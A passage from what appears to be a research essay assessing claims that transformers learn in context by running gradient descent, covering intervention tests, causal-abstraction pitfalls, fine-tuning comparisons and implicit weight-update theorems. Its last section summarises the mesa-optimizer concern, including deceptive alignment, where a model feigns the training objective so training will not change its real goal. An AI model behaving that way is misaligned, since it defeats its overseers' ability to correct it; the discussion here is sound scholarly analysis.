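Under gradient descent, if an experimenter changes the weight by $\delta$ along a direction in which the examples have variance $s$, the next step leaves a change of $(1-\eta s)\,\delta$. How quickly the network should undo the change therefore depends on the examples, and the experimenter can test this by varying them.

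Changing only the query's label slot doesn't distinguish the label-updating construction of von Oswald and colleagues from a network that adds precomputed increments. The example labels still contain the old errors, so the result here would be 3.5 in both cases.

Copying the whole state from another prompt doesn't work either. A prompt with the same inputs and a true weight of 6 does give an estimate of 3 after the first step. But by then its example labels hold the remaining errors for that problem, so copying them makes the network continue towards 6, with 4.5 as its next estimate.

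The right intervention takes the query's slot from the prompt with a true weight of 6 and the example labels from a prompt with a true weight of $-2$. After one step, the labels in the second prompt are $-x_i$, which are also the residuals for a true weight of 2 and an estimate of 3. The next layer then gives 2.5, as gradient descent should. An unexpected result is evidence that the model doesn't run the algorithm only if the experimenter knows where and how the algorithm stores its state.

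### Published interventions on regression networks

Kantamneni and colleagues come closest to this design. For each of their 25 transformers, they learned how hidden states depend on $w$ and $w^2$, and used this to rewrite the states as if $w$ were 0.5 on every prompt. They then divided each transformer's prediction by the query to see which weight it had used. The intervention worked in 4 transformers, worked partly in 5, and failed in 16. Where a transformer encoded $w$ through its square, the results included both 0.5 and $-0.5$, as expected, since the two have the same square.

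The four successes are good evidence that those networks estimate a weight and then apply it to the query. But gradient descent, ridge regression and least squares all do that, so the successes don't show how the networks arrive at the estimate.

The failures are harder to interpret than Kantamneni and colleagues suggest. They propose that a network uses a method if and only if one can change the method's intermediate quantity and get the predicted output. But an iterative method should correct the changed value if its later steps can still use the examples. Suppose the true weight is $-0.5$, the experimenter sets the estimate to 0.5, and two gradient steps remain, each removing half the error. The estimate moves to 0 and then to $-0.25$. The experimenter would record a failure, even though the network ran gradient descent correctly. I doubt this explains most of the 16 failures, since many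 of the smaller networks didn't encode $w$ at all, but the published test can't rule it out.

Other experiments move information about the task from one prompt to another. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, trained a three-layer transformer on six-dimensional regression, then copied one internal state from a prompt with examples into a prompt with only a query. The mean squared error was about 0.25, compared with 1.2 for guessing without any information about the task. The copied state evidently gives later layers a good deal of information about the hidden weights. This worked less well in deeper networks, where the information seemed to be spread over several layers.

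Yang and colleagues also found that, in one attention head, each label's token attended mainly to itself and to the previous label's token. They interpret this as updating the task information one example at a time. That would fit stochastic gradient descent, or the Sherman–Morrison update for ridge regression, better than gradient descent on all the examples at once. However, they only observed attention weights and did not intervene on the updates.

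Han, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, used a task with 16 input coordinates in four groups of four. Only one group, not identified in the prompt, affected the labels in each prompt. After training, the states in the fifth of 12 layers formed a separate cluster for each group. Replacing a prompt's states in that layer with the average for its own group lowered the error, and using another group's average raised it sharply. The network therefore identifies the relevant coordinates and uses this information in later layers. It could then apply gradient descent or any other regression method to those four coordinates.

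A fourth set of interventions suggests that one network can contain two methods. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) trained 16-layer transformers on noisy regression in six dimensions. When training used only three weight vectors, the internal states lay close to weighted averages of three "task vectors", and the averaging weights tracked the Bayesian probability of each task. The researchers replaced these averaging weights with random ones and compared the outputs with the predictions for the new mixture. The typical discrepancy was 2.8 without the replacement and 1.1 with it. This shows a causal effect, but an imprecise one, because 1.1 is still large relative to the labels, which have a typical size of about 2.5.

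They then trained networks on three common tasks, which made up 90% of the data, and many rare ones. In layers 9 to 12, they suppressed the part of the state in the space spanned by the common tasks' vectors. This removed 84% of what the network gained from its examples on the common tasks and did no harm on unfamiliar tasks. Suppressing a different, nearly perpendicular part removed 85% of the gain on unfamiliar tasks and only 3% on the common ones. Suppressing random parts of the same size had almost no effect. The researchers subtracted more than the whole of the perpendicular part, which is harsher than deleting it, but the random parts' small effect makes it unlikely that this alone caused the damage.

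If these results hold more widely, a network may run different algorithms on familiar and unfamiliar tasks. That possibility makes tests on unfamiliar prompts harder to interpret, because a network that departs from gradient descent on those prompts could have switched to another method. Yan, Yang and Zhong say that the perpendicular part doesn't explain how the network handles unfamiliar tasks. It shows where the information is, but not the steps that produce it.

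All these interventions change or remove the result of a network's inference about the task. A limited search found no published experiment on a regression transformer that replaces an intermediate estimate and checks whether the next layers correct it as gradient descent would.

### When several algorithms fit the same network

Suppose someone ran that experiment and gradient descent passed. Two papers from 2025 show why this might still not identify the algorithm.

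Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to check almost exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler logical operations. One way is to check that at least one input is true but not both. Another is to check separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first". These ways have different intermediate variables, so they are different algorithms.

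Méloux and colleagues took two candidate algorithms and tried every way of assigning their variables to groups of neurons in a network. Under 159 of these assignments, every interchange intervention had the predicted effect. Both algorithms had such assignments, so the network perfectly matched two incompatible accounts of how it worked. Across networks of different sizes, fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect assignment, and the number of perfect assignments grew quickly with network size.

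In principle, fewer algorithms should match a network trained on regression than one trained on XOR. A logical variable has only two values, so two algorithms can easily agree on the effect of changing it. When the variable is an estimated weight, gradient descent predicts exactly how much of a change will remain, such as half or 87.5%. Méloux and colleagues also found fewer perfect matches when they trained a network on several logical functions at once, up to about four. More demanding tasks seem to narrow the possibilities, though nobody has done the same count for a regression network.

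*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that if the alignment map can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it. Researchers usually don't know which activations represent a variable, so they train the map to make the interventions succeed. A common method, distributed alignment search, uses a linear map that rotates the hidden state, and lets selected coordinates of the rotated state stand for the variables.

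Most of the theorem's conditions are mild. The set of possible inputs must be countable, and the network must be large enough for its layers to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order. No two inputs may produce the same hidden state in any layer, and every layer must have some hidden state that leads to each possible output. Under these conditions, an unrestricted map can do the algorithm's work itself. It can identify the input from a hidden state, compute the algorithm's output after an intervention, and select a hidden state that makes the network produce that output. The theorem covers networks with discrete outputs, but this construction doesn't seem to depend on that.

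Sutter and colleagues also found such maps in experiments. In one task, a small network received two pairs of vectors and had to decide whether the vectors were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. Using a flexible nonlinear map, they matched a sensible algorithm to *randomly initialised* networks, which had learned no algorithm. More than 80% of the interventions gave the predicted answer, whereas guessing would be right about half the time.

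The match on interventions was perfect even for untrained language models on the task of deciding who received something in a sentence about two people. So a high score on interchange interventions can reflect what the map has learned instead of what the network does.

### Restricting the map and adding controls

Allowing only simple maps can help researchers avoid attributing to a network an algorithm it doesn't run, but they may then miss the one it does run. This is the dilemma in the title of Sutter and colleagues' paper. With linear maps, they got a good match for the language models only late in training, at about the time the models learned the task. They were inclined to see this as support for linear maps, but admitted that they couldn't justify the intuition formally. Using only linear maps also assumes that networks store the relevant information linearly. The probes of Akyürek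 and colleagues suggest that regression transformers store weight vectors nonlinearly, so a linear map might miss a real gradient step.

For some regression networks, we can avoid much of the problem by fixing the map before looking at any interventions. In linear attention networks whose weights match the hand-built ones, the construction already specifies which entry of each token holds the remaining label, so we don't have to search for the map and can't overfit it. In a standard transformer, an experimenter could train the map to read the estimate from ordinary runs alone, then use interventions only for testing.

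Untrained networks are a natural control for any remaining search. If the same procedure matches gradient descent to a random network nearly as well as to a trained one, the match is weak evidence that the trained network runs gradient descent. New kinds of input are another check. Sutter and colleagues found that their maps failed on sentences with names that weren't in the maps' training data. They suggest that a map has to work on new cases before we can learn anything about the network from it.

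Méloux and colleagues discuss combining several criteria, an idea they take from cognitive neuroscience. This helps only if an explanation could meet some of the criteria and fail others. Kantamneni and colleagues require that probes can recover the weight, that better networks encode it better, that it explains most of the variation in some hidden state, and that changing it has the predicted effect. Meeting all four is more convincing than a probe alone, but any method that computes the same final estimate could do so. Trained weights, rates of progress and the correction of altered states would make a better combination, because competing methods that agree on one of these can differ on another.

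There may also be no need for a unique answer. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying quantities but predict the same results. Someone who wants to forecast or control a network's behavior may be content with any account that lets them do so reliably. But the claim that transformers run gradient descent is more specific, and its defenders have usually offered it as an account of what happens inside the network.

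### A test protocol

An experiment that could identify gradient descent seems feasible with existing methods. The experimenter would train several transformers, each from a different random seed, on prompts whose inputs vary more in some directions than in others, and would change those directions from prompt to prompt. The rival algorithms would then make different predictions, and a fixed preconditioner could not hide the differences. The experimenter would fit each rival's parameters to the network's ordinary predictions and then freeze them.

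The main intervention changes the provisional weight after a middle layer and measures how much of the change remains after the next. Suppose the step size is 0.5 and each layer takes one step:

| Rival | Left where $s = 0.25$ | Left where $s = 1.5$ | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 87.5% | 25% | The fraction left doesn't fall along one straight line as $s$ rises |
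| Gradient descent with a fixed preconditioner | Depends on the direction | Depends on the direction | The same direction needs a different step size on different prompts |
| GD++ | Set by the transformed inputs | Set by the transformed inputs | The fractions differ from those its frozen parameters give |
| Newton's method on the loss | 0% | 0% | Part of the change remains |
| Iterative Newton, with only the weight changed | 0% | 0% | Part of the change remains |
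| Increments computed in advance | 100% | 100% | The network corrects any of the change |

The prediction after the next layer is also read by a probe, so the experimenter should check the network's final output too. If four gradient steps are left, 59% of the change should remain in that output where $s = 0.25$, but only about 0.4% where $s = 1.5$, which may be too small to measure given the limited precision of trained transformers. Changes along low-variance directions are therefore the most useful.

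A second intervention separates the two versions of Newton's method. A stored inverse depends only on the inputs, so it is identical for two prompts with the same inputs and different labels, and swapping it between them has no effect. Swapping it between prompts with different inputs should change the prediction by an amount that the iteration formula gives. If no part of the state behaves this way, the result counts against iterative Newton's method. The result counts against gradient descent if both swaps have the expected effects and altering the provisional weight alone doesn't change the prediction.

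Telling gradient descent with momentum apart from plain gradient descent requires a third measurement. Vladymyrov and colleagues describe the layers of trained linear transformers as something like preconditioned gradient descent "with momentum-like behavior". If the network stores the momentum separately, altering a weight has the same effect after one step as in plain gradient descent, but a different effect after two. With $s = 1$ and a momentum of 0.5, a quarter of the change remains after two steps of plain gradient descent, and none remains with momentum. If a network matches plain gradient descent after one step but not after two, that would be evidence against the plain version.

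The controls should include networks whose weights are set by hand to run the rival algorithms, covering as many rivals as possible. If the procedure can't tell these networks apart, it can't show which algorithm a trained network runs. It should find no algorithm in untrained networks, or in networks trained with the same hidden weights on every prompt. Changing the hidden state by the same amount in random directions should not produce the predicted effects. The altered states should resemble ones that occur on ordinary prompts, since a network may respond erratically to a state it would never produce itself.

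The experimenter should also decide in advance how close a result must be to a prediction to count as a match. A network that leaves 85% of the change in one direction and 28% in the other would support plain gradient descent, because the rivals' predictions are much further away. If it leaves 60% in both, it is correcting its estimate, but not by the gradient of squared error with this step size. If networks with different seeds match different rows of the table, training on these prompts does not produce a single algorithm.

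## The claim applied to language models

The test protocol for regression networks depends on a known loss, the squared error on the examples in the prompt. A language model trained on ordinary text has no such loss, so anyone who thinks it learns in context by gradient descent has to specify which weights change and which loss decreases.

Von Oswald and colleagues' construction changes the weights of a small linear model that exists only implicitly in the activations, and the gradient has a simple formula. Dai and colleagues claim instead that a prompt acts on a language model as fine-tuning would, meaning further training of the model's own weights. The gradient for fine-tuning comes from the whole transformer's next-token loss and involves every layer. Deutch, Magar and colleagues point out in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) that the two lines of work use "gradient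 descent" in incompatible senses. So even a complete proof that regression networks run gradient descent on a small internal model would not support the claim about fine-tuning.

### From a gradient update to attention and back

Dai and colleagues start with an ordinary linear layer with weights $W_0$. Training it on inputs $x'_i$ adds a matrix $\Delta W = \sum_i e_i x_i'^\top$, where $e_i$ is the error signal for example $i$: the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, times minus the learning rate. For a new input $x$, the trained layer gives

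$$(W_0 + \Delta W)\,x = W_0 x + \sum_i e_i\,(x'_i \cdot x)$$

The sum on the right is linear attention. The error signals are the values, the training inputs are the keys, and the new input is the query.

Dai and colleagues then apply the argument in reverse. When they drop the softmax from a language model's attention, the demonstrations (the worked examples in the prompt) add $\sum_i v_i k_i^\top$ to the matrix that the layer would apply without them (the "zero-shot" case). This sum has the same form as a gradient update, so they call the values $v_i$ "meta-gradients". On their account, the model computes these meta-gradients on its forward pass, and attention applies them.

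Still, nothing in the algebra makes the values error signals. For any values, even random numbers, we can invent a dataset for which they are. If the inputs are the keys and the targets are $W_0 k_i + v_i$, one gradient step on squared error, with a step size of one, adds exactly $\sum_i v_i k_i^\top$ to $W_0$. For example, if the keys are 1 and 2, the values are 3 and $-1$, and the starting weight is 2, then the targets are 5 and 3, and the gradient step moves the weight to 3.

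The abstract of *In-Context Learning behaves as a greedy layer-wise gradient descent algorithm* equates one layer of linearised attention with one gradient step on "a specific dataset", "without additional assumptions on the model parameters", and presents this as an advance. But an equality that needs no assumptions about the parameters also holds for an untrained model, so we can't use it to learn what training did.

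### The comparison with fine-tuning

Dai and colleagues also ran experiments with two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, on six text-classification datasets, most of them about sentiment. They compared giving each model up to 32 demonstrations in the prompt with fine-tuning it on the same demonstrations and then giving it the query alone. To make the two procedures comparable, they fine-tuned only the key and value matrices, in a single pass through the examples in the same order as the prompt. They cite the shared data, order and focus on attention as similarities between in-context learning and fine-tuning, although these follow largely from how they designed the fine-tuning.

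The smaller model was more accurate with the demonstrations in its prompt than after fine-tuning. Averaged over the six datasets, it got 76% of answers right with the demonstrations, 64% after fine-tuning and 55% with neither.

One of Dai and colleagues' measures is the share of queries corrected by fine-tuning that in-context learning also corrected. It averaged 86% for the smaller model and 89% for the larger. These averages are less impressive because in-context learning corrected most mistakes anyway. On SST2, a sentiment dataset, the smaller model's accuracies imply that in-context learning fixed at least 75% of all the zero-shot mistakes. A procedure whose corrections were unrelated to those of in-context learning would therefore be expected to score at least 75%, compared with the 92% that Dai and colleagues measured for fine-tuning.

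Their other measures compare activity inside the model. SimAOU compares how in-context learning and fine-tuning change the output of each attention layer, using the cosine of the angle between the changes. It averaged 0.19 for the smaller model and 0.23 for the larger, against roughly zero for random changes. SimAM compares how strongly the model attends to each token of the query. For the smaller model, the attention pattern under in-context learning had a similarity of 0.34 to the original model's and 0.44 to the fine-tuned model's.

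These scores are low for two procedures that supposedly do the same thing. The random baseline is also easy to beat, because a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to almost any other direction. Two methods that both improve a model's answers could easily be more similar to each other than to a random direction.

Dai and colleagues also built a new kind of attention modelled on momentum, adding a running average of past values to each output. It raised average accuracy on six in-context tasks from 51.9% to 54.7%. They take the improvement as support for their account, but note that the change makes attention give more weight to recent tokens, which earlier work had found helpful. That would explain the improvement without gradient descent.

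### Untrained models as a baseline

Deutch and colleagues repeated the comparison on the smaller model and added untrained transformers as the missing control. One had entirely random weights, and another kept only the trained embeddings and normalization layers.

Deutch and colleagues also corrected the measures. Dai and colleagues had rescaled each attention output to length one before subtracting, which can make unrelated changes look similar. Suppose the original output $z$ has length 1, and the two procedures add vectors $r$ and $r'$ of length $\sqrt{3}$, perpendicular to $z$ and to each other. Both new outputs have length 2. After rescaling, the changes are $(r-z)/2$ and $(r'-z)/2$. Because they share the component $-z/2$, their cosine is 1/4, higher than both averages that Dai and colleagues reported. Without the rescaling, the average SimAOU that Deutch and colleagues measured fell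 from 0.19 to 0.10.

SimAM had a different flaw. It compared whole attention patterns, so two procedures that barely changed the original pattern would score close to 1. Deutch and colleagues compared the changes instead, in a measure they call SimAM$_\Delta$. Averaging their results over the five datasets on which they ran the baselines gives:

| Network | SimAOU, corrected | SimAM$_\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|
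| Trained | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Trained embeddings and normalization only | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Untrained | 0.09 | 0.15 |

Deutch and colleagues conclude that untrained models score at least as high as trained ones. This is true of SimAOU, but on SimAM$_\Delta$ the trained model scores higher on average, mostly because of one dataset where it scored 0.31 and the untrained model 0.05. So training may have produced a weak signal in the attention patterns, but there is no sign of one in the similarity of attention outputs, which affect the model's predictions more directly.

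Deutch and colleagues also found a reason to doubt that a forward pass could imitate fine-tuning. A prompt's effect on the output of layer 5 can depend only on layers 1 to 5, but the gradient for layer 5 also depends on every later layer, because the loss comes at the end. They therefore tried a variant of fine-tuning in which each layer makes its own prediction of the next token, through the model's output head, and is updated using only the error in that prediction. This variant matched in-context learning better, with SimAOU rising from 0.10 to 0.17 and SimAM$_\Delta$ from 0.27 to 0.34 over six datasets. They are cautious about this result, partly because the variant also makes much larger updates, which might raise the scores for unrelated reasons.

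### Fine-tuning LLaMA on the same examples

Shen and colleagues challenged the claim by arguing that the hand-built weights in the regression papers look nothing like those of real language models, and by directly comparing the outputs of in-context learning and fine-tuning.

In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, the key and query matrices are almost entirely zeros. In a model the size of LLaMA-7B, which has seven billion parameters, only about one entry in 16,000 would be non-zero. Shen and colleagues found that LLaMA-7B's actual matrices are far less sparse. They also tracked another model, GPT-J, over a stretch of training in which its weights kept changing but its in-context accuracy hardly did. They take this as evidence against an algorithm that needs one specific set of weights.

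I don't find either argument convincing. If we rotate the coordinates in which a linear-attention network stores its tokens, and rotate its matrices to match, the zeros in the matrices disappear but every prediction stays the same. There is no particular reason for a language model to keep inputs and labels in separate coordinates. Many different weights also compute the same function, so weights can drift while the algorithm stays fixed. The missing zeros and drifting weights are evidence against a literal copy of the hand-built matrices in a language model, but not against the algorithm.

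Shen and colleagues have a stronger argument from the order of the examples, which ordinary gradient descent ignores. When they shuffled eight examples in the prompt, LLaMA-7B's output probabilities varied considerably. Deutch and colleagues reply that order also matters to gradient descent if it takes the examples one at a time, as Dai and colleagues' fine-tuning did. Shen and colleagues had tested this too, and found that in-context learning was still much more sensitive to order than stochastic gradient descent or Adam, a popular variant. But the sensitivity of those methods depends on the learning rate, so the result makes sequential gradient descent less likely without ruling it out.

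To compare the two procedures directly, they prompted LLaMA-7B with one to eight demonstrations from four classification datasets, and separately fine-tuned it on the same demonstrations for 200 passes at several learning rates. In some runs they fine-tuned the whole model, and in others only the value matrix of one middle or one deep layer. They measured accuracy, how many of the ten most probable next tokens the two procedures shared, and how similar the probabilities of those shared tokens were.

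In-context learning differed clearly from every kind of fine-tuning on all three measures. Reordering the demonstrations in a prompt changed the model's output less than switching to fine-tuning did. Fine-tuning on eight examples reached only 36% to 49% accuracy, depending on the dataset. With 512 examples it reached 65% to 75%, which Shen and colleagues describe as comparable to in-context learning with far fewer examples. They suggest that a prompt helps the model recognise a task it already knows, whereas fine-tuning on a few examples overfits.

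This is good evidence that in-context learning is not equivalent to those fine-tuning runs. But 200 passes is far more than the single pass that Dai and colleagues proposed. Shen and colleagues also found that fine-tuned models mostly overlapped little with each other when the learning rate and number of passes differed, so a low overlap with in-context learning is weaker evidence than it seems.

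The runs that changed only one value matrix were meant to test for a small internal model like the one in the regression construction, but they don't quite do so because they still follow the gradient of the language model's own loss. A small internal model would have its own loss, and a test for it would have to specify that loss. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not search all possible sub-models and conclude that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis.

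### A context as a change to the weights

In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) avoid the approximation that weakened Dai and colleagues' argument. Their result is exact and keeps the softmax.

The feed-forward network that follows attention in each layer begins by multiplying its input by a matrix $W$. Let $a$ be the attention output at the query token when the model receives the query alone, and $a_C$ the output when it also receives a context $C$. In a simplified layer, the output with the context is identical to the output *without* the context if we replace $W$ with $W + \Delta W$, where

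$$\Delta W = \frac{W(a_C - a)\,a^\top}{\lVert a\rVert^2}$$

Multiplying $\Delta W$ by $a$ gives $W(a_C - a)$, so $(W + \Delta W)\,a = W a_C$, and the rest of the layer receives the same numbers as before. This requires only that $a$ is not zero. The update has rank one (it is a single column times a single row) and is the smallest change to $W$ that gives the same product. Real transformer layers also add the attention output directly to their result, so for them the theorem also adds $a_C - a$ to a bias. Applying the same argument layer by layer covers a whole network.

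Suppose $W = (1, 4)$, $a = (2, 0)$ and $a_C = (3, 1)$. With the context, the product $Wa_C$ is $3 + 4 = 7$. The formula gives $\Delta W = (2.5, 0)$, and the changed weights $(3.5, 4)$ applied to $a$ also give 7. But the update is correct only for this query. For another query with $a = (1, 1)$ and $a_C = (1, 2)$, the right product is 9, but the weights computed for the first query give 7.5. The formula therefore requires a new set of weights for each query, whereas ordinary training produces one set for all of them.

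Dherin and colleagues note that the theorem holds for any prompt, with or without examples, and for any weights, including those of an untrained network. It also holds if a recurrent network replaces attention. It requires only that a matrix multiply a vector that depends on the context, because we can always change a matrix so that it maps a given non-zero vector to any vector we choose.

They then express the effect of reading a prompt token by token as a series of gradient steps. They define a separate loss for each step from the step itself, and each loss is linear in the weights. In the 2026 revision, they acknowledge that *any* sequence of additive updates can be written this way. For example, a weight that goes from 0 to 7 to $-3$ follows gradient descent with a step size of one if the first loss is $-7w$ and the second is $10w$. They say the result is informative because each gradient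 measures how much one more token changes the attention output.

### Mechanism or redescription?

Dherin and colleagues are mostly clear about this. They call the update "implicit" because the hardware never computes it, and they contrast their approach with work that studies the computation a network actually performs. By that account, the theorem is a redescription. Yet in their conclusion they also refer to an "exact mechanistic description of inference" and suggest that editing a model's weights intervenes on the same mechanism the model uses to adapt to a prompt. The theorem doesn't support these claims. Calculating $\Delta W$ requires $a_C$, which already contains everything that attention extracted from the context. An explanation of in-context learning would have to show how attention extracted it.

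Some of their experiments are more informative because they could have failed. The researchers trained a transformer on linear regression and compared the implicit updates with ordinary fine-tuning of the same feed-forward weights on the same examples. Both reduced the test loss in similar ways, and their updates pointed in similar directions. An untrained network would be a natural control here too.

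In another experiment, the implicit updates shrank steadily as an attention-based network read more examples, but stayed erratic in a recurrent one. Dherin and colleagues suggest that this explains why recurrent networks are worse at in-context learning. The difference between the networks is real, but the size of each update is just the change in $W a_C$ divided by the length of $a$, so one could measure it from the activations without referring to weight updates.

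Later papers have extended the theorem to more realistic networks. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) covers every token position and the usual arrangement of normalization layers, and confirms the result on a five-layer regression transformer. Its general formula holds for any two inputs to the feed-forward network, which makes it even clearer that the theorem doesn't depend on learning.

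Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, extend the equivalence between context and weight changes to the designs behind Gemma, Llama, Falcon and mixture-of-experts models. In one test, they asked Gemma 3 for a weather forecast for Mars from the perspective of a slightly annoyed robot. They then removed the prompt and changed the weights to compensate, recalculating the change for every new token. At full numerical precision, the altered model chose the same tokens as the original.

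This confirms the algebra in a real language model, but the prompt contained only an instruction, with no examples to learn from. The method also has to run the model with the prompt first, to record the activations that the altered weights must reproduce. Goldwaser and colleagues point out that infinitely many weight updates would give the same output, and that in principle updating the last layer alone could reproduce the effect of the whole context. They chose small updates spread over all the layers, partly because these are easier to interpret. The theorem therefore can't show where in the network any learning took place. They also list as a limitation that the equivalence "does not imply that the transformer explicitly executes this exact learning algorithm".

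The most promising extension looks for a single update that works for many queries. Dherin and colleagues fitted one to as many as 100 queries on a one-layer regression transformer, and its accuracy on new queries improved as they used more queries to fit it. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) develops the same idea for language models, and Goldwaser and colleagues call such a reusable update a "thought patch". Unlike the exact theorem, this approach could fail, because one fixed change is not guaranteed to reproduce a prompt's effect on queries outside the fitting set. Success would show that the prompt acts somewhat like a fixed change to the model, but not that gradient descent produced the change.

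### What an equivalence has to exclude

An equivalence with gradient descent can explain what a trained model does only if it would be false of some other model. For the claim that a language model runs gradient descent to meet this condition, its defenders would have to choose the loss before looking at the activations. One candidate is the loss on the labels in the prompt, computed from the predictions of the model's own output layer.

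It would then count against the claim if untrained networks passed the test, if different queries needed different changes to the weights, or if wrong labels didn't pull the model towards wrong answers, since gradient descent fits whatever labels it receives. The evidence on labels is mixed. Dherin and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that random labels did little harm to in-context learning, but also later work in which larger models started to learn from switched labels.

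The size of each example's effect offers a more specific test. With the usual loss for predicting tokens, the error signal for the correct label is proportional to one minus the probability the model already gives it. If the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.5 in one example and 0.99 in another, the first should therefore have about 50 times the error signal of the second. Many other learning methods also respond more to surprising examples, so a rough trend wouldn't be enough to show gradient descent. The effect would have to vary with the remaining error as the chosen loss predicts, including when an experimenter changes the model's provisional answer partway through the network.

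## What follows for the claim that transformers contain learned optimizers

AI safety researchers cared about the regression results because they worry that training could produce a network that runs its own optimization algorithm, aimed at something its designers never chose. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) described this danger three years before the first regression papers. When small transformers then seemed to run gradient descent, some readers took them as real examples.

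### The 2019 definition of a mesa-optimizer

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through options, such as outputs, plans or strategies, for ones that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside it. Training fits this definition because it searches for network weights that lower a loss. If the trained network is itself an optimizer, they call it a mesa-optimizer. They call the training loss the base objective, and whatever the network uses to score its own options the mesa-objective.

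You can't tell from a system's behaviour whether it meets this definition. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but its designer searched for a way to do that, and the cap itself does no searching. Hubinger and colleagues therefore distinguish the mesa-objective from the behavioral objective, which is whatever the system's behaviour appears to maximise. Every object has a behavioral objective, but it can be uninformative. For example, a bottle cap perfectly maximises a score that is 1 if it does what it in fact does and 0 otherwise.

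"Risks from Learned Optimization" warns that a system could turn out to be a powerful optimizer without anyone intending it, and take extreme actions to raise its score. It also warns that the mesa-objective could differ from the base objective without anyone noticing during training. In its example, an agent is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, an agent with the objective "reach something red" would competently navigate to the wrong thing. A network that had only memorised routes would more likely get lost.

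In the worst case they considered, which they call deceptive alignment, a mesa-optimizer understands that it is in training and behaves as if it had the base objective so that training won't change its real objective. They didn't think the machine learning systems of 2019 contained dangerous mesa-optimizers.

### Constructing an objective and then solving it

Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, adopted the term but used it differently. In the abstract of a workshop version, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues define mesa-optimization as a learned process in the forward pass that constructs an internal learning objective and then finds its solution through optimization. This definition concerns fitting a model to the data in the input and doesn't mention choosing among plans or actions.

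The networks in this paper did not train on regression prompts. They learned to predict the next vector in a sequence where each vector $s_{t+1}$ is the previous one multiplied by a hidden matrix $W$, plus noise, with a new $W$ for every sequence. (Harder versions hid part of each vector or made the rule nonlinear.) The proposed inner objective is the squared error of a candidate matrix $\Phi$ on the sequence so far:

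$$L_t(\Phi) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} \lVert s_{t'+1} - \Phi s_{t'}\rVert^2$$

A single layer of linear attention learned almost exactly one gradient step on this objective, with a learned step size and starting point. Six-layer linear networks were harder to interpret. A formula with 16 numbers per attention head could replace the 3,200 trained ones with almost no loss of accuracy, but von Oswald and colleagues could not match it exactly to any algorithm they had proposed.

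Von Oswald and colleagues used linear probes. Probes for the next vector became more accurate from layer to layer, as did probes for the current vector multiplied by a regularised inverse, $(SS^\top + I/\lambda)^{-1}$, where the columns of $S$ are the earlier vectors. The second result suggests matrix inversion more than plain gradient descent. The researchers describe a hybrid algorithm that improves its prediction while making the remaining problem easier to solve.

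They found similar patterns in standard transformers with softmax attention. The first layer learned to copy each vector into the following token, so each token held both an input and its target. The error of a seven-layer transformer closely followed that of a seven-step hand-built algorithm, which they had tuned for accuracy, not to imitate the transformer. But as with regression, two accurate predictors tend to have similar errors even if they use different algorithms.

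The hand-built algorithm is an odd example of gradient descent because only its last layer takes a gradient step on $L_t$. Most of its layers multiply the current vector by a better and better approximation of the inverse, and until the last layer the algorithm has no candidate $\Phi$ to improve. The earlier layers solve a system of linear equations step by step, so one could still call them a search, but for a transformed input rather than a model of the sequence.

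Von Oswald and colleagues also designed the mesa-layer, which computes the regularised least-squares solution directly from a formula. One such layer predicted better than six layers of linear attention. The mesa-layer solves an objective built from the context, as the 2023 definition requires, but it doesn't perform the search through candidates that the 2019 definition requires. Its solver is built in, so the model only has to learn which inputs and targets to give the solver. Hubinger and colleagues had considered this kind of arrangement, which they called "hard-coded optimization", as a possible way to make learned optimizers less of a problem.

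### From matching outputs to misaligned goals

The argument from the regression results to worries about inner goals has five steps:

1. On regression prompts, a transformer's outputs match those of gradient descent.
2. So the transformer runs gradient descent.
3. Gradient descent is a search for weights that score well on an objective.
4. The transformer represents that objective internally.
5. So worries about misaligned inner goals apply to it.

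Tests of trained weights and of behavior on unfamiliar inputs support the inference that single linear layers whose outputs match those of gradient descent are running it, but count against plain gradient descent in standard transformers. A forum exchange shows how easily people can accept this inference for one kind of network and then apply it to another.

The LessWrong user abhayesian wrote that the regression papers provide "sufficient behavioral evidence" that transformers implement something close to gradient descent. One reason was that Garg and colleagues' 12-layer transformers learned small neural networks from examples in the prompt about as well as a network trained on the same examples with 5,000 steps of gradient descent. Another was that Akyürek and colleagues' probes recovered the regression weights from later layers.

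Neither reason is specific to gradient descent. Twelve layers at one step each would give 12 steps, so matching the result of 5,000 steps suggests either a much faster method or another accurate predictor. The probes found a quantity that any successful regression method might compute.

Later, another user remarked that transformers seem to take gradient steps on an abstract version of whatever problem they face. Abhayesian asked for a reference and doubted that this held beyond toy models on toy tasks, for example in Llama or GPT-4. The other user replied by quoting abhayesian's earlier comment. Abhayesian's two comments are compatible, though, because the evidence abhayesian had accepted came from small transformers trained on the same tasks the researchers tested.

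### Optimizers other than gradient descent

A standard transformer that doesn't run gradient descent could still be an optimizer. The convergence rates in some regression transformers look more like those of Newton's method, which is also an optimization algorithm. But a transformer could also use a formula instead of optimizing. In the earlier one-dimensional example, with inputs 1 and 2 and labels 3 and 6, it could divide 15 by 5 to get a weight of 3 without considering any other weight.

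These procedures fare differently under the two definitions:

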